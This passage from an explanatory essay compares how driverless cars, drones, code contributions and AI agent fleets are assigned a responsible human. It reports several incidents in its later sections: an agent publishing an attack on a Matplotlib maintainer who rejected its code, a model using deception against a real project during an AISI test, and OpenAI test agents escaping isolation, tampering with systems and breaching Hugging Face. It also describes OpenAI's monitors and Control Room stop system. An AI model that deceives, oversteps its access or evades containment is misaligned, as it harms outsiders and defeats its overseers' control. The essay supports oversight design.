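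The assistants advise the cars but do not drive them. When a car's software cannot resolve a situation, it sends them a question, and it can use or reject their advice. Nobody watches the car continuously. Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week. With seventy assistants on duty at all times, they work a total of 11,760 hours a week, or less than two minutes per ride.

This is enough only because the cars rarely need help and can usually stop while they wait for it. A stationary taxi may block a street, but it normally does less harm than one that keeps driving without the help it needs. The billing fleet could copy this by holding any letter that an agent flagged as doubtful, but the agent that misread the tariff would not have flagged its letters. A robotaxi that misjudges a junction may not ask for help either, but people notice a crash immediately, whereas a household may take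 weeks to dispute a bill.

Most of Waymo's remote assistants also have little control over the vehicles. Waymo told US lawmakers that only its US-based Event Response Team, which handles crashes and safety incidents, could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Some of the other assistants work in the Philippines.

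Remote assistance practices vary between self-driving vehicle companies. Senator Edward Markey, a critic of the industry, wrote to seven of them in February 2026, and Senator Markey's office (2026) described the result as a patchwork of safety practices. According to the office, Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, replied that its remote assistants could offer only information or advice. Markey wants stricter standards for remote assistance when a vehicle has no safety driver.

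Waymo's fleet had grown to about 4,000 cars by October, and the company planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Dimauro (2026) in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*. At February's ratio, a fleet of 20,000 would need about 467 assistants on duty. If Waymo kept only 70, each would have about 286 cars, almost the number of agents the billing manager had.

No assistant is the human-of-record for a car. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when they see a driverless car break a traffic rule, because there is no driver to ticket. An assistant who gives terrible advice might lose her job, but legal responsibility for the car's driving rests mainly with the company.

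### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, requires every driverless vehicle to have a "technical supervisor", who must be a human being rather than a company. The supervisor must be able to deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres. A 2022 regulation also requires the supervisor to have a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree.

If the vehicle cannot continue without breaking a traffic rule, for instance because a fallen tree blocks its lane, it must stop safely and propose a way round. The supervisor then assesses the proposal and decides whether to allow it. She must also deactivate the vehicle when its systems signal that this is necessary. She does not have to watch it constantly, and the Act sets no maximum number of vehicles per supervisor.

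The vehicle's keeper, normally the company running the service, is strictly liable to people the vehicle injures, just like the keeper of an ordinary German car. The supervisor is liable only if she was at fault, and the keeper's compulsory insurance must cover her too. This resembles the arrangement that made most sense for the billing fleet, in which the supplier pays for the harm and the manager answers for duties she can carry out.

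Germany can leave the number of vehicles per supervisor open partly because each vehicle must recognise its own limits and reach a safe state without the supervisor's help. An AI agent that met the same standard would stop before sending a doubtful letter and propose an alternative. No regulator approves billing agents on that basis, so a German-style supervisor of the 300 agents would lack the technical safeguards that make the job manageable.

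### Britain's licensed operators

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts responsibility on organisations. An "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, answers to the regulator for how a vehicle drives itself. If a vehicle has no one on board who could take over, a licensed operator must oversee its journeys.

A person in the driving seat of a car that is driving itself cannot be prosecuted for the way it drives. She keeps other duties, such as having insurance, and must take over if the car properly signals her to. Parliament has therefore removed an obvious "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human is blamed for a decision the software made.

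Under the Act, a company may have to nominate one individual to be responsible for the information it gives the regulator, and withholding or falsifying safety information can be a crime. The nominee's responsibility resembles Sternberg's responsibility for his pharmacy's drug records more than a driver's responsibility for a car. One person can reasonably answer for the honesty of a company's safety data whether the company has 40 cars or 4,000.

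Under an earlier law from 2018, the insurer compensates victims first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, so victims do not have to wait for the regulator to find the responsible company. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to have the 2024 Act fully in force in the second half of 2027.

### Drones and the operations supervisor

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, started from a much lower ratio. Under its existing rules for small drones, known as Part 107, the pilot is responsible and may fly only one drone at a time unless the FAA grants a waiver.

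In 2025 the FAA proposed rules, called Part 108, for drones that fly beyond the pilot's sight. According to AirData, which sells software for managing drone fleets, the rules would move responsibility for compliance from the individual pilot to the organisation operating the drones. That organisation, usually a company, would have to appoint an operations supervisor, who could qualify through training, experience or expertise. Pilot Institute, a drone training school, quotes the FAA's description of the supervisor as the "final authority" on the safe and secure operation of all the drones.

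The supervisor, much like a pharmacist-in-charge, answers for the whole operation while others handle individual flights. AirData also describes a flight coordinator, who monitors flights as they happen and can oversee several aircraft. However, according to SkyTrade's guide to the proposal, a flight needs a coordinator only if the manufacturer's operating instructions require one. On that reading, a sufficiently automated drone could fly without anyone assigned to watch it, though the company would still have a named supervisor.

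The proposal also limits the size of a fleet, which none of the proposals for AI agents do. A company with a permit, the simpler type of approval, could have up to 100 active drones for delivering packages, or 25 for surveying. To run more, it would need a certificate, which requires a safety management system (a formal process for finding and reducing risks). The limit applies to the company, so it doesn't establish how many drones a supervisor can handle. Still, a company would have to show more evidence of control as its fleet grew, whereas the billing manager could go from ten agents to 310 without asking anyone.

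These details may have changed. The FAA reopened the consultation in January 2026 to hear more about how drones should detect and give way to other aircraft, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. Harrison's *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (2026) reports that the FAA sent the final rule for White House review on 10 July, one of the last stages before publication, but that the text was not yet public.

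### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Software fleets can be much bigger than these and need no permit. In November 2026 OpenAI described putting 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. The example appears in a Japanese news report on the company's safety measures, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI gave two of its reasons for strict controls on research as the size of such fleets, which can be larger than those its customers run, and the huge number of training actions that no human looks at one by one.

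This is an exceptional project at a leading laboratory. Developers who wanted to follow their coding agents' work mostly ran eight or fewer sessions at once, and nobody could follow 10,000 agents individually.

OpenAI describes models that may act on their own for hours, days or even weeks. A manager who waited for such an agent's final report might not learn of a mistake made on the first day until two weeks later. Reviewing the agent's work every morning would let the manager see some of it much sooner.

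Anthropic has published the clearest figures on how much one person's agents produce. According to Infobae, the company reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Engineers increasingly directed and reviewed code instead of writing it line by line.

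If reading a day's code carefully took an engineer one hour in 2024, reading 45 times as much would take more than a working week. Volume is a crude measure of the work, because some code is repetitive and automatic tests can check part of it. But the increase is so large that engineers must either read a much smaller share or leave much of the reading to software.

日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI generally requires employees who use its coding tool, Codex, to turn on Auto-Review, which judges whether an action looks risky and refers risky ones back to the user. The employee therefore sees only the actions that the software considers risky. This makes a large fleet practical, but her review can catch only the risks that the software recognises.

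### Signing for code written by AI

The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, has a stricter rule. Every change needs a "Signed-off-by" line, in which a contributor certifies that they have the right to submit the code. The project's guidance forbids AI tools from adding this line, and the person who adds it must review all the AI-written code and take full responsibility for it.

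Linux's sign-off rule works much like an engineer's seal. The signature stays with the change permanently, so an investigator can see who vouched for a particular line. Linux has no licensing board, but maintainers can lose trust in a contributor who signs careless work and may stop accepting that person's changes.

A signature, like an engineer's seal, is better suited to finished work than to an agent's ongoing conduct. The billing manager could sign a new letter template before her agents used it, but she could not sign 90 separate decisions about who owed money.

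A sign-off rule also fails if people sign automatically. At 45 times the old volume, an engineer might approve a change because the tests passed and the summary seemed sensible. The company would have a name for every change, just as the Hyatt's owners had a review stamp on every shop drawing, but neither a name nor a stamp proves that someone checked the work carefully.

### An owner who stayed anonymous

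In February 2026, an AI agent with no named responsible person submitted a change to Matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because the project wanted a human who understood each contribution. The agent then published an article attacking his motives.

The agent's work carried only an invented name. Its owner eventually contacted Shambaugh anonymously and so faced no public consequences. Probably only the owner had full power to stop the agent, though the websites it used could have closed its accounts. Shambaugh could reject its code and reply to the article, but he could not switch it off.

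This is almost the reverse of a moral crumple zone, because the person with the most control took none of the blame and a bystander had to deal with the damage. The owner would be responsible whether or not they knew about the article before it appeared. If they approved it, they would be responsible for a personal attack, and if they never looked, they would be responsible for leaving an agent free to publish whatever it produced.

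Matplotlib's rule kept the change out of its code but could not make the agent's owner come forward. A legal duty to name a human-of-record would probably have failed too, unless someone enforced it where the agent acted. For example, the website that hosted the code could require the digital "dog collar" that Weinstock suggested, though it would still have to detect agents posing as people.

### A test that reached a real project

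In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, was testing the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. During the test, the model acted against a real software project and used deception to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer. The institute's October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, says that no harm resulted.

The two responsible organisations were easy to identify. Anthropic had trained the model and later called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The institute had run the test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. It could have prevented contact with outsiders before the test began, whereas the maintainer had no say in the settings.

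A named person at the institute could fairly answer for those settings, but not for how Anthropic had trained the model. Having one human-of-record for the agent would have treated two different failures as one. The person who authorised the test might have taken the blame for dishonesty she could not have trained out of the model, and Anthropic would have had less to explain.

The institute then replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. This did not lower the rate of attacks, although the model, when asked separately, often said that attacking would be harmful. An authority envelope written only as instructions would therefore have been weak protection. Blocking the connection to the outside project would have worked whether or not the model followed its instructions, and someone could have checked the block before the test started.

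### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In the same month, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had been testing the agents' cyber abilities in an environment that was supposed to isolate them from the internet. The breach prompted several bills in Congress. OpenAI's technical report is more useful than the bills for working out who could have stopped the breach. The table shows what the company's staff had noticed, and when.

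| Date in 2026 | What staff had noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| **26 May** | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents continued to exchange messages |
| **27 June** | A security alert led responders to one of the cyber evaluations | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
| **5 July** | After a shared service failed, responders found signs of administrator-level tampering | OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
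| **11 to 13 July** | OpenAI had not yet detected the attack | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| **16 to 17 July** | Hugging Face announced a breach | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| **19 to 20 July** | A new alert led OpenAI to connect its agents with the breach | OpenAI stopped the evaluations and informed Hugging Face |

Two weeks before the break-in, the on-call staff had linked the alert to agents that were using an internal service to pass messages and reach other parts of the network, and they could recommend stopping the run. Whoever gave the advice that night was responding to one alert. Others had chosen the evaluation, switched off some of the models' safeguards and given many agents the same password for the shared service, so the blame does not belong to that person alone.

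Information also failed to reach the people in charge. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not see the significance of the agents' messages in early July, although one of its teams had observed some of them in May. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the security research firm IANS, similarly emphasises missed warnings and gaps in monitoring and governance.

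If OpenAI had named a senior manager for cyber evaluations, there would have been one person to receive these warnings. Under the UK's reasonable steps test, a regulator could have asked her whether staff had to report forbidden internet access to her, and why she let evaluations resume two days after finding the tampering. She might have had good answers, since OpenAI had closed the weaknesses it knew about before the agents found another. But both questions are about decisions that a person had time to think about, unlike the thousands of actions the agents took afterwards.

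OpenAI answered for the breach as a company. It announced the incident on 21 July, brought in outside investigators and shut down the research model that had driven most of the activity. It accepted that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some early signals.

### Thirty minutes to rule out a problem

OpenAI has since given its responders a firmer duty to act on alerts. Its monitors examine the models' written reasoning and actions, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. Responders can also end an experiment. OpenAI is working on a way to stop evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page.

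This reverses the burden of proof that the responders faced in June. The activity behind that alert was real, so under the new rule they should have paused the evaluation. The rule's weak point is the word "false", because a responder who considers strange behaviour harmless may treat a correct alert as a false one. Recording who dismissed each alert, and why, would make it harder to dismiss correct alerts casually.

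OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate was made with hindsight, and the people paged would still have had to make the right decision. The company also plans to clarify who may pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart, and which teams must take part.

An on-call rota can name someone for every hour of the night, much as a pharmacy always has a pharmacist on duty. A fleet also needs an equivalent of the pharmacist-in-charge, which a list of teams doesn't provide. That person answers for the rota itself, including whether responders have enough training and whether managers support them when they stop an expensive run.

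### Stopping a fleet in 35 seconds

OpenAI has also built a central way to stop agents. Its *Control Room* describes a system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. OpenAI included the system among the safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026.

Each job has an ID, which a monitor or a member of staff marks in Control Room to stop the job. When the job next requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it does not. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay of up to 35 seconds, which arises because the software briefly stores recent permissions to save work. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that monitoring models can pause a job themselves when the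 risk is high enough.

The design deals with two common problems with stop buttons. Researchers do not have to build a stop function into each program, because every agent needs output from the model to continue. An agent also cannot escape by disabling the button, because if Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from frontier research jobs until Control Room is working again.

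On 20 September, an agent in training used a gap in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job did not stop for about two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞. Compared with that, 35 seconds is negligible. Most of the delay came after the person began checking, so a faster button would have helped only if someone had been ready to press it sooner.

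Control Room also covers only research. OpenAI's public services have separate emergency procedures, so the billing manager could not rely on it even if her agents used an OpenAI model. Her employer, the electricity supplier, would need its own version. Suppose that version paused any batch that produced more than ten final demands, even while the manager was asleep, and the pause took 35 seconds to take effect. If the agent sent a letter every two seconds, about 17 more would go out before it stopped. Roughly 28 households would receive a false demand instead of 90.

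She would still have had to choose the limit of ten before she went home. A limit of 100 would have stopped nothing, and a limit of one might have paused so many legitimate batches that a colleague switched the rule off. Setting the limit is a much better use of a named person than watching 300 agents, because she can test it on old accounts, ask others about it and explain it to a regulator later.

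The other decision left to a person is when to start again. After the September incident, OpenAI kept the training and evaluation of its most capable models paused until 1 October while it investigated the cause and added two independent layers of blocking. In July, it had resumed cyber evaluations two days after finding the tampering, and the agents reached the internet the next day. If a company required one named person to sign each restart, she would have the investigators' findings and the power to refuse, and no agents would be running while she decided.
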